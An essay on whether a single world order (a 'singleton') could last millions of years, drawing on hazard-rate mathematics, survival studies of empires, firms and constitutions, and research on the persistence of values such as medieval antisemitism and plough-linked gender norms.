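# Whether a single world order could last: institutional decay, value drift and the feasibility of a singleton

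## What a singleton is, and the argument that none can last

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and no rival can displace it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and brought it into discussions of humanity's long-term future. Writers disagree about how long such an order could last. Some think it could last for millions of years, especially if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ran it. Others observe that empires, laws, religions and moral codes have all risen and declined, and expect a world order built from similar institutions and beliefs to decline too. A permanent order, good or bad, would fix the conditions of life for all later generations rather than for one period of history.

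### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says a singleton's top agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Two singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton while independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach.

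The agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, he would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. The other example is a moral code that enforces itself, for instance by telling its followers to favour fellow followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check who complies, holdouts do better by joining, and it may spread until everyone follows it. If it also prescribes enough to steer world society towards goals, it is a singleton.

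A singleton can contain many people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It does not require total coordination, in which all agents in a society act towards the same ends. Bostrom (1998), in the mailing-list message *Singleton and programming*, wrote that the idea implies no unity of mind and leaves open which goal the order serves; the goal might even be to let everyone pursue their own ends without coercion. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity need only behave "roughly like a coherent agent". A machine singleton might control only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life.

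A singleton can survive committed dissenters as long as they cannot threaten it, whereas total coordination ends as soon as the first ones appear. A world republic could therefore survive its citizens losing any particular shared belief, provided that its police, courts and revenue collection still worked. The self-enforcing code and the convergence of values are more vulnerable, because they consist of shared belief and would have no separate institutions to maintain order if people stopped believing.

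### The singleton hypothesis and the claim of permanence

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thinks it more likely true than not. As evidence, he cites the long growth in the scale of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He also cites technologies that might help one agency gain or keep control, such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, though he notes that cryptography could make strongly centralised control harder.

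The hypothesis concerns only whether a singleton forms, so a world government that lasted ten years would make it true. Bostrom's only claim about duration is that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", and for that, surveillance, mind control and other security technologies would have to become good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging. This condition does not cover the slow failure of the security apparatus itself, or a change of mind among those who direct it.

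Later writers have made the claim more concrete without removing the doubt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, because the government would have no competing states and could draw on AI supporters, whose loyalty would be easier to secure than people's. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) is more sceptical, finding it unclear whether a state that won a race to build advanced AI could even remain internally stable. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists that step among the weakest in his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

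### The argument that everything wanes

The opposing argument starts from what holds any order together. A coordination technology is any social device that gets people to act together, such as a taboo, a religion, a law, an ideology or an office. The essay *Social technology* describes devices of this sort as tools that lower the cost of cooperation, and points out that people had to invent currency, law and government, however natural these now seem. (Taboos and religions belong on the list whether or not anybody designed them.) The argument then runs:

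1. A singleton lasts only while coordination technologies hold it together.
2. Every coordination technology waxes and wanes.
3. Therefore every singleton ends.

The economist Robin Hanson comes close to this in *Will World Government Rot?*. Large software systems accumulate tangled dependencies until their owners discard them and start again. Legal codes grow more complex and harder to change. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Hanson contrasts these with whole biospheres and industries with many diverse firms, which seem to go on accumulating innovations. He asks which group global governance belongs to but does not settle the question. Not all his examples of rot involve a growing risk of death. On the evidence he cites, a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, even though its growth slows. Roman law had become unwieldy when the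 emperor Justinian had it restructured, and the simplified code later supplied the basis for Napoleon's. That looks more like repair than an ending, although Justinian's empire later fell.

The premises do not establish the conclusion. Premise 2 concerns each device separately, and a singleton could replace its devices one at a time, with law taking over as a religion fades and a new ideology supporting the law. The conclusion follows only if too many devices eventually fail together, before replacements are ready. There is some reason to expect this, since an order that uses the same institutions everywhere has the same faults everywhere, and it has no successful neighbour to copy. Hanson adds that weaker outside competition leaves politicians freer to fight one another and to divert public resources to themselves.

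But the lack of neighbours also protects a decaying order. Bostrom notes that in a world of many states, competitors may overtake or invade a country that stagnates, its people may leave, and foreign examples may inspire reform. None of this would happen inside a singleton. Institutional decay, an institution's gradual loss of the ability to do what it was set up to do, could then go very far without bringing the institution down. The inference from past empires is weakest here, because those empires had rivals that could conquer them as they decayed.

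Two proposed mechanisms of waning would affect only some singletons. *Why so much Moloch*, an essay on why people fail to cooperate when all would gain by it, suggests that societies invent new ways to coordinate and then grow until those ways break down. An order that already covers the planet can grow little further unless it settles space. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI with human interests, holds that virtually every system of rigid top-down control breeds pressure to overturn it. It doesn't support this generalisation with a count of cases, and Bostrom had already warned against assuming that a singleton must be rigid. A singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. Premise 1 would also be much weaker if machines did the essential work and could cooperate without taboos or faith, though this leaves open whether the machines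 would keep their values.

Hanson does not treat decay as certain. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he recalls worrying that a world government might rot, but says that a competent one with bad values worries him more.

### Organisation, supremacy and values

"The singleton ended" can mean three things. The organisation may fail, so that its offices, courts or machines stop working as a whole. It may lose its supremacy but keep working. For example, a world government with healthy institutions would cease to be a singleton if a space colony became truly independent of it. Or its values may change while it stays intact and supreme. Value drift is a change in the goals of an agent or institution that its earlier self did not intend and would not endorse.

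The physicist Jess Riedel's definition of lock-in relies on the distinction between a world order and its values. As *What is lock-in* reports it, values become locked in when a singleton run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, has values that do not change over time. A singleton whose values change is still a singleton, but it has not locked them in. Values can also outlast a singleton, since a successor regime might adopt them.

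How much change counts as failure is partly a matter of choice. *What is lock-in* proposes error bounds, just as the Great Wall of China remains the same wall though some of its bricks have moved. This is much harder to accept for values than for a wall, because a small change to who counts as a citizen, for example, could alter everything else the order does. Two historians could agree on every event in a regime's history and still disagree about whether its values had lasted.

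### Hazard rates

The hazard rate puts the dispute into numbers. It is the chance that something which has survived so far ends in the next unit of time. If a singleton has the same small chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and its chance of getting through *T* years is that figure multiplied by itself *T* times, which comes very close to

S(T) = exp(−hT).

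An even chance of survival requires *hT* = ln 2, or about 0.693. For a million years, *h* must be about 7 in 10 million per year.

| Yearly hazard | Time to an even chance of having ended | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 1 in 22,000 | effectively nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | 37% | effectively nil |
| 7 in 10 million | about 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |
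| 1 in 1 billion | 693 million years | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

An institution with a 99.93% chance of surviving each thousand years would be very robust by ordinary standards, but it would have only about an even chance of lasting a million years. Those odds correspond to an annual risk of collapse of about 7 in 10 million. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. This upper limit is higher than 7 in 10 million, so the evidence behind it does not by itself guarantee even the human species an even chance of surviving another million years.

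The hazards of different failures also add up. Suppose that the organisation, its supremacy and its values each face an independent hazard of 7 in 10 million a year. Each then has about a one in two chance of lasting a million years, and the chance that all three last that long is about one in eight.

Hazards can change over time. The chance of surviving to time *T* is exp(−H), where *H* is the sum of all the hazards up to *T* (strictly, the area under the hazard curve). A regime has a chance above zero of lasting for ever only if *H* stays finite as *T* grows without limit. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually adds up to more than any finite number. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove their results for catastrophes that would end or permanently ruin civilisation, but the mathematics is the same for a regime.

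A falling hazard may not be enough either. Suppose two singletons each start with a yearly hazard of half a per cent, which halves over the first century. In the first, the hazard keeps halving every hundred years, so the total comes to about 0.72 and the chance of lasting for ever is 49%. In the second, each halving takes twice as long as the one before (a hundred years, then two hundred, then four hundred). This order grows safer every year, but its hazards add up without limit, so it is certain to end at some time. It has an even chance of ending within 300 years and a 1% chance of lasting a million. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which safety measures push the hazard down while new technology pushes it up, and whether the total is finite depends on which of the two moves faster. A permanent singleton would need its safety measures to keep outpacing new technology indefinitely.

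### "Ends eventually" and "ends soon"

Physics alone probably rules out a singleton that lasts for ever. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues that no agency could prevent the heat death of the universe, after which no information processing can take place, or the spontaneous decay of the vacuum, if ours is unstable. It concludes that no singleton could have the power to prevent every threat to itself. If Bostrom's definition requires that power, it probably applies to nothing. It makes better sense to read the definition as requiring power over the challengers that could arise during a limited time, which the agency may later lose. The philosopher Christian Tarsney allows for something similar in his work on predicting the far future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, he includes "exogenous nullifying events", outside events that wipe out a difference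 someone has made to the world, however persistent it would otherwise have been.

The conclusion that every singleton ends is thus very likely true, but it implies almost nothing about the next million years. It requires only that the yearly hazards add up without limit, whereas a singleton is likely to end within a given period only if the hazards add up to about 0.7 in that time. A singleton with a yearly hazard of one in a billion will end eventually, yet it has an even chance of lasting 693 million years. For the argument from waning to count against stability over millions of years, premise 2 must specify how fast coordination technologies fail compared with how fast an order without rivals can renew them.

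Nobody knows that rate, and this uncertainty changes the forecast. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) works out what follows when a hazard is constant but unknown. If a singleton's yearly hazard is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1%, its chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that chance comes from the small possibility that the true hazard is a few in a million or less. If the hazard were known to be 0.5%, the average of that range, surviving that long would be practically impossible. Each century the singleton survives is also evidence against the higher hazards, so its expected remaining life grows even though the order has become no sturdier.

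The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on treating all hazard rates as equally likely. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to a rate of practically zero would put the chance of lasting a million years at 10% or more. Ord shows that if the hazard rate certainly exceeds some fixed floor, the long tail eventually disappears and the chance of survival again falls exponentially. Those who believe decay is inevitable therefore need evidence of a floor well above 7 in 10 million a year. The obvious place to look is the recorded lifespans of states and other organisations, but all of these existed in a world with rivals.

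## How long states, empires and other organisations have lasted

Historians have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of states. Several researchers have analysed those dates using survival analysis, a statistical method from medicine that estimates what share of a population reaches each age and how the risk of ending changes with age. They estimate that a past empire had about a one in 300 chance of ending in any given year. A singleton would need a yearly risk nearly 5,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Whether a singleton would face a risk similar to that of past empires depends largely on why those empires fell, and the historical records of the causes are poor.

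If states face the same risk of ending each year, whatever their age, their lifespans follow an exponential distribution, with many short lives, progressively fewer long ones, and the same expected remaining life at every age. If states wear out as people do, the risk rises with age, and fewer states reach old age than an exponential distribution predicts.

### Empires and states

Samuel Arbesman analysed the lifespans of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), using lists that Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. The lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, so an empire 200 years old was about as likely to fall in the next year as one 20 years old. The sample is small, and Kemp points out in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that it omits some empires from the period it covers.

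Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. These figures closely match an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is about 69% of the mean, or 207 years here. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted curves, showed no sign of a departure from constant hazard (p = 0.71). Ciliberti notes that a high p-value does not prove the distribution is exponential. The test was also easier to pass than usual because the predicted curve took its mean from the same 168 lifespans.

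He then estimated how empires changed in size over their lives by counting the modern countries each one covered. The average empire started at about two-thirds of its greatest size, grew for 80% of its life, shrank somewhat, and was still close to its average size over its lifetime when it ended. Almost all the shrinking occurred in empires that lasted more than three centuries. Shorter-lived ones typically grew by half, stayed at that size and then ended abruptly.

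Late contraction is compatible with a risk of collapse that does not change with age, even though it may look like ageing. Ciliberti compared empires by the fraction of their total lifespan that had passed, so any territory an empire lost while collapsing appears as a final phase. The point at which 80% of an empire's life has passed can be identified only after it ends.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. They analysed 324 states from Kemp's MOROS dataset and found the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a large databank of world history. This ageing is much milder than in humans, whose risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies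 more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

### Why the studies disagree about ageing

Part of the disagreement comes from which short-lived states each sample contains. Ciliberti's includes the Third Reich, the First Mexican Empire, the Korean Empire and Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, all of which lasted only a few years. Similar states may be missing from the other two datasets. Seshat's researchers mostly sampled history at hundred-year intervals, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates enters the data only if somebody deliberately adds it. Other short-lived states left few traces or were recorded as revolutionary interludes, as the eleven-year English Commonwealth might be.

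Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, worked out what such gaps would do. Suppose that every state faces the same constant hazard *a*, and that the chance of a state's entering the dataset rises with its lifespan *t* as 1 − exp(−*bt*). The lifespans in the dataset then follow

f(t) ∝ (1 − exp(−bt)) × exp(−at).

The first factor removes most of the states that died young, and the second is the ordinary exponential decline. Their product starts near zero, rises to a peak and then falls. The histogram of recorded lifespans has the same shape, with a peak at around 200 years. A hazard that rises with a state's age can also produce this shape. Wand compared the two explanations with the Akaike criterion, a score that balances fit against the number of parameters. On the MOROS data the scores differed by about 1.1, too little to favour either explanation.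 On the Seshat data the ageing model did somewhat better. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but this evidence does not establish whether young states were sturdier or whether the weak ones are missing from the historical record.

The samples also differ in which long-lived states they include. Kemp excluded polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including Elam and the Venetian Empire, which are both among Ciliberti's five longest-lived cases.

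How researchers date states matters as much as which states they include. Ciliberti's source treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one continuous polity but gives each Chinese dynasty its own entry. MOROS may count Rome's change from republic to empire, and changes of dynasty in China, as the end of a state. Even when researchers agree that a state collapsed, there can be two possible dates. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) explains the researchers' use of ranges with the example of Constantinople, which Crusaders partitioned in 1204 and the Ottomans took in 1453. Splitting one long history at its internal upheavals replaces a very long lifespan in the data with several medium ones, which could help create a peak at around two centuries.

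The statistical questions also differed. Ciliberti tested whether the data rule out a constant hazard, while Scheffer and colleagues compared several hazard curves to find the best fit. The same lifespans can be consistent with a constant hazard and still fit a rising one better, particularly since the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weakest at the extremes of a distribution, where the very young states are.

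This disagreement matters less for a singleton than it might seem, because it concerns only the first two centuries, and an order that lasted a million years would spend 99.98% of its life beyond them. Scheffer and colleagues find a roughly constant hazard after two centuries, and Arbesman and Ciliberti find one at every age. None of the three studies finds that the hazard of old states keeps rising, which would make very long survival far harder, or that it falls towards zero, which permanence would require.

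### Rulers, companies and constitutions

Other organisations show no common pattern of ageing either. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes a study of the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, which found that they ended at a constant rate of about 7% a year, a half-life of 10 years. Social and political tensions may well have accumulated during long reigns, but these were no more likely to end in a given year than short ones.

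*Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) fits a power law to the time before an emperor's violent death, which implies that the danger fell the longer an emperor had survived. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African regimes, reports that the risk of a regime ending was U-shaped in some countries (high at first, then flat, then rising) and followed different patterns in others.

Samples of companies are far larger. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. They counted a firm as born in the first year it reported sales and dead in the year it stopped reporting them. Thousands of the firms were still alive in 2009, and leaving them out biases the estimated half-life downwards, to about 7 years. Including them as firms that lasted at least until 2009 raises it to between 10 and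 12 years. A firm's risk of dying in a given year was roughly constant across ages and business sectors, although fewer firms than expected died in their first few years on the market.

National constitutions are closer to what a founder of a singleton would want to preserve, since their drafters usually intend them to last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half last more than nineteen years. Their early data covered about 760 constitutions adopted since the American one took effect in 1789. The University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007) gives average lifespans of about 10 years for African constitutions and 12.4 for Latin American ones.

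A constitution's yearly risk of death rises to a peak of about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty, according to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). The risk may fall because people grow attached to constitutions that last, or because the weak ones have already gone. Elkins and colleagues find that certain design features can also lower the risk substantially. But even at age fifty, the yearly risk is nearly 30,000 times the 7 in 10 million required for an even chance of lasting a million years.

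### From three centuries to a million years

If empires last 300 years on average and the hazard is constant, an empire has a chance of exp(−1,000/300), or about 3.6%, of lasting 1,000 years. Arbesman's mean of 220 years gives about 1.1%. With the 300-year mean, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 3 in a million billion, and the chance of lasting a million years is less than 1 in 10^1,400. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a hazard roughly 4,800 times lower.

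Those 1,400 zeros cannot be taken literally, because they depend on assuming that every state faces the same constant hazard and that this hazard continues for two hundred times as long as states have existed.

The company data show how such an extrapolation can go wrong. Daepp and colleagues calculate that, at a hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million firms would survive for a century and none would reach 200 years. Yet several firms in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the world's oldest company, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Either those firms differ in kind from listed North American companies, or the hazard is much lower for some firms than for others. If hazards vary, the more fragile firms tend to fail first, so a curve that fits the first few decades will understate how many firms last for centuries.

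Ciliberti's empires are weak evidence of the same thing. An exponential curve with a mean of 298 years predicts that about six of the 168 will last more than 1,000 years, which fits his list of the longest-lived. It predicts only 0.2 empires lasting 2,000 years, but the data contain two of about that age, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India. A few states may really have had much lower hazards. But Kemp left out Elam, and generous dating could explain the surplus.

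Historical lifespans can also count against very long stability, but they cannot establish it. The historical record contains no years of government by a singleton. The empires Ciliberti studied lasted about 50,000 years in total. Even if a record of that length consisted entirely of states without rivals, none of which had ended, it would show only that the yearly hazard was probably below 6 in 100,000, by the usual statistical standard. A state would need a hazard nearly 90 times lower than that to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

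### What counts as an end

In imperial China, reigns, dynasties and the office of emperor lasted for very different lengths of time. Reigns had a half-life of 10 years. Dynasties seldom lasted beyond about 300 years, according to a researcher quoted in Washington State University's account of the Scheffer study. The office of emperor lasted more than 2,100 years, with interruptions and rival claimants. A hazard rate estimated from reigns would therefore greatly overstate the risk of the office itself ending.

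MOROS mixes these levels. Kemp says that an entry may end with a full collapse of political and economic institutions, a change in the form of government, or a coup that replaced one ruling family with another. A world government could undergo a change of form or a coup and still be a singleton, as long as some agency remained supreme throughout. Counting these events as deaths makes the historical hazard too high for a question about supremacy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which hosts MOROS, describes a stricter version of the dataset, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. That version suits the singleton question better, though it still defines a state's end as the loss of independence to other powers.

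The measured lifespan of companies depends heavily on what counts as a death. In the study by Daepp and colleagues, mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together account for 8%. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted, and the other exits happened independently of them, the half-life of a firm would rise from about 10 years to about 125.

Definitions can also overstate how long a state's values lasted. In the data Ciliberti used, the Roman Empire survives its conversion to Christianity, the loss of its western half and a change in its main language of government. Someone measuring how long its values lasted would have recorded an end long before 1453. The 300-year figure may therefore underestimate how long a supreme organisation would last and overestimate how long it would keep its purposes.

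### Taking conquest out of the data

If most past states ended by conquest, their lifespans reflect a danger that a singleton would not face. Counting only the states that ended in other ways would avoid this problem, but the datasets do not yet allow it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk still plans to add to its MOROS dataset whether each state ended by collapse, transformation, conquest or dynastic shift. Seshat has coded about 160 historical crises, with external conquest as one possible outcome. Its entry for the collapse of Egypt's Old Kingdom around 2150 BCE records revolution, civil war and fragmentation but no external conquest. A large state can therefore end without being conquered, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

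*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model to simulate agrarian states in the Old World. The states grow, annex one another and sometimes break down when they have more elites than positions for them. In the model's standard runs, which give a rough estimate, 30% of states collapse internally and their neighbours annex the rest.

If the same share held in history, and conquest was independent of a state's internal condition, removing a share *c* of the deaths would leave a hazard of (1 − *c*)/300 a year. The table shows the effect of different shares.

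| Share of ends due to conquest | Mean lifespan without conquest | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 years | 3.6% | effectively nil |
| 50% | 600 years | 19% | effectively nil |
| 70% (as in the simulation) | 1,000 years | 37% | effectively nil |
| 99% | 30,000 years | 97% | 3 in a million billion |
| 99.98% | 1.5 million years | 99.9% | 51% |

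If conquest accounts for the same share of endings as in the simulation, states free from conquest would last a little over three times as long. That is a large gain by historical standards, but the hazard would still be more than 1,400 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. For removing conquest alone to give that chance, all but about one in 5,000 of the recorded ends would have to be conquests, which is implausible given the historical record. The remaining reduction would have to come from something else, such as better institutions or technology that past states lacked.

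However, the assumption of independence is doubtful, and correcting it could move the estimate either way. Conquerors often succeed against states that are already weak. According to Washington State University, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, who co-wrote the Scheffer study, calls such shocks triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. If an invader conquers a state that was about to fail anyway, removing the invader extends the state's life by only a few years, and the table is too optimistic.

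On the other hand, rivals cause the end of many states that no dataset would label as conquered. A government may go bankrupt paying for a war it wins, or fall to rebels whom a neighbour has armed. A state without neighbours would not face those dangers either, so the table would be too pessimistic. Similarly, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that wars and other outside shocks destabilise constitutional orders, so a domestic replacement of a constitution may have a foreign cause.

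Rivalry may also explain why older empires were no less likely to fall than younger ones. Ciliberti invokes the "Red Queen" effect from evolutionary biology, in which competitors must keep adapting to hold their place because their rivals are adapting too. In his model of growth, a state expands by about 1% a year until pressure from its neighbours holds it back, and it is also subject to random outside shocks. An order without neighbours would not face this competition. It might become safer with age as it learned from its mistakes, or it might grow careless, which is Hanson's worry about world government. Ciliberti's data cannot show which is more likely, because every empire in them had competitors. He suggests that large empires tended to fall to rare shocks such as a massive invasion, a climate crisis or a natural catastrophe, and of these a singleton would be exempt only from invasion.

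Studies of territory also have difficulty separating internal decay from defeat. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fit one curve of rise, peak and decline to fourteen empires and attribute the decline to an administrative burden that grows exponentially. In their equation, an empire's growth rate is proportional to 1 − exp(*αt*), where *t* is the time since its peak and *α* is the rate at which the burden grows. If *α* is positive, the empire must shrink after its peak, so the equation cannot describe an empire that levels off and stays the same size.

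The same curve also fits Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany, which enemy coalitions defeated, so a good fit is weak evidence that administrative burden caused the decline. The paper also smooths out some sudden losses of territory as probable artefacts of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822. But that loss was real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822, and a theory of gradual decline should explain such sudden losses.

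The best available substitute for a state without rivals is a very large empire, which few neighbours can threaten. Kemp's figures suggest that the largest empires had shorter lives than states in general, so conquest was probably not the main obstacle to a long life. *Goliath’s Curse*, Peace Magazine's review of his book of that name, gives the average lifespan of a mega-empire as 155 years, while *How societies evolved into fear-dominated goliaths*, an essay on the same book, gives about 326 years for states in general. In the simulation of Old World states, the largest empires faced little risk of annexation, and all of them collapsed from within.

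Neither comparison is decisive. The simulation assumes a mechanism of internal collapse that acts on every agrarian state, so it can show what follows from that mechanism but not whether it would affect a differently organised state. Many real mega-empires were hasty conquests that their founders' heirs could not hold together, and MOROS counts an empire as a mega-empire once it reaches one million square kilometres, less than 1% of the Earth's land. Even the Mongol Empire, at about 24 million square kilometres, held only a sixth of that land. Unlike the Mongol successor states, rebels against a world government would have nowhere to break away to and no foreign powers to deal with.

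## How long taboos, beliefs and values have lasted

A singleton could keep all its offices and still lose its founders' values, so we need to know how long beliefs, customs and taboos last as well as how long states do. Economists have studied this by identifying places that had a particular attitude or custom in the distant past and checking whether they still differ from other places centuries later. Some of these persistence studies report traces of beliefs that are nearly six hundred years old. Critics reply that many of the traces are statistical artefacts, and surveys have recorded other values changing almost completely within one lifetime.

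### Antisemitism in German towns

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many towns accused their Jewish inhabitants of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Other towns left theirs alone. After Germany's defeat in the First World War, antisemitism rose across the country, and mobs again attacked Jews in some towns but not others. *Persecution Perpetuated*, by Voigtländer and Voth, compares the two patterns in 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods, 235 of which had a pogrom in 1348–50.

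| Outcome | Towns with a medieval pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% (19 of 232) | 1.1% (1 of 88) |
| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Attack on the synagogue, 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Würzburg, for example, had pogroms in 1147, in 1298, during the Black Death and again in the 1920s, and the Nazi Party won 6.3% of its vote in 1928. Aachen, by contrast, has no record of medieval violence against Jews, although the citizens of Brussels wrote to warn its authorities about well-poisoning in 1349. It also had no pogrom in the 1920s, and the Nazi Party won only 1% of its vote in 1928.

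Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. In many towns, then, hostility toward Jews must have persisted after they were gone. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that parents passed it on, with help from passion plays, church sculptures and local festivals. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 massacre of Jews every year until 1968. Most of the towns were small, and few outsiders moved or married into them.

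Medieval pogroms did not predict twentieth-century antisemitism in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, and the link was weaker in southern German cities that were open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Rule by a bishop and geographical isolation made no clear difference. Voigtländer and Voth think migration is the more likely explanation, because fast-growing cities filled up with people whose parents had learned their attitudes elsewhere. Trade did not necessarily make people more tolerant, since the open southern cities were on average about as antisemitic as their neighbours.

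The link was weak even where it held. Of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom, 213 had none in the 1920s. The correlation is 0.17, so the medieval pogroms account for about 3% of the variation in the later ones. The comparison also depends on very few cases. Towns with a medieval pogrom were about seven times as likely as other towns to have one in the 1920s, but if one more town without a medieval pogrom had attacked its Jews in the 1920s, that ratio would have fallen to under four.

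A study of this kind measures whether places keep their *relative* positions, which they can do even when the general level of a belief changes greatly. Antisemitic parties won significant shares of the German vote in the 1890s and had almost disappeared by 1914, but hatred of Jews surged again after the war. The same towns may have been the most hostile throughout. A founder who wanted a world order to keep its values would care about the general level, which in this case rose and fell within decades.

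### The plough and women's work

A second well-known study concerns a norm that may be thousands of years old. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that beliefs about women's work go back to how people's ancestors prepared the soil. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes more upper-body strength than using a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after small children. Where farmers adopted the plough, men therefore tended to work in the fields and women in the home, and people came to regard this arrangement as natural.

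Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea by combining ethnographic records of traditional farming with modern surveys and employment figures. Descendants of plough-using societies held less equal views about men and women at work, and fewer of their women had jobs, owned firms or held political office. Societies that already favoured men may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so the three economists also used the suitability of each group's ancestral land for different cereals. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing far more than sorghum and millet do, and attitudes to women do not affect local soil and climate. This analysis gave similar results.

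Alesina and colleagues also looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets, the ones whose ancestors used the plough still held less equal views. This suggests that families pass on the belief itself, and that it does not depend only on laws and industries. The researchers describe such beliefs as rules of thumb about what is proper, which save people the effort of working out each decision afresh. People may therefore keep applying them after the original reason has gone.

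Traditional plough use has a modest effect on women's roles today. According to figures quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024), it accounts for 6% of the variation in women's participation in the labour force, 11% in female ownership of firms and 3% in women's participation in politics. Norms linked to the plough still have some influence, but they no longer determine how most societies arrange work.

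### Spatial correlation

Both studies compare places, and neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways. Two characteristics that both change gradually from north to south will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other. A hundred neighbouring towns also provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used invented data to show how misleading it can be to ignore the similarity of neighbouring places. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two variables independently, but made nearby towns similar in each. A sound test should find a significant relationship in about 5% of such trials, but a standard test that ignored the similarity of neighbours did so in 38%.

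Conley and Kelly then re-analysed one leading result from each of 30 published persistence studies. They removed broad geographical trends and treated the data as a handful of large regions, usually four, instead of hundreds of places. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. One links the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition to income today, and the other links folk tales in which tricksters get punished to present-day trust. The link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote had a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 7% of the time. For the plough and women's employment, the p-value was 0.18 or 0.28, depending on the method. In 18 of the 27 studies that they could divide into regions, at least one region showed the opposite relationship to the whole sample.

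Others have reached similar conclusions about the method. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half. Müller and Watson's *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024) found that strong dependence between neighbouring places produces false positives even with the usual corrections.

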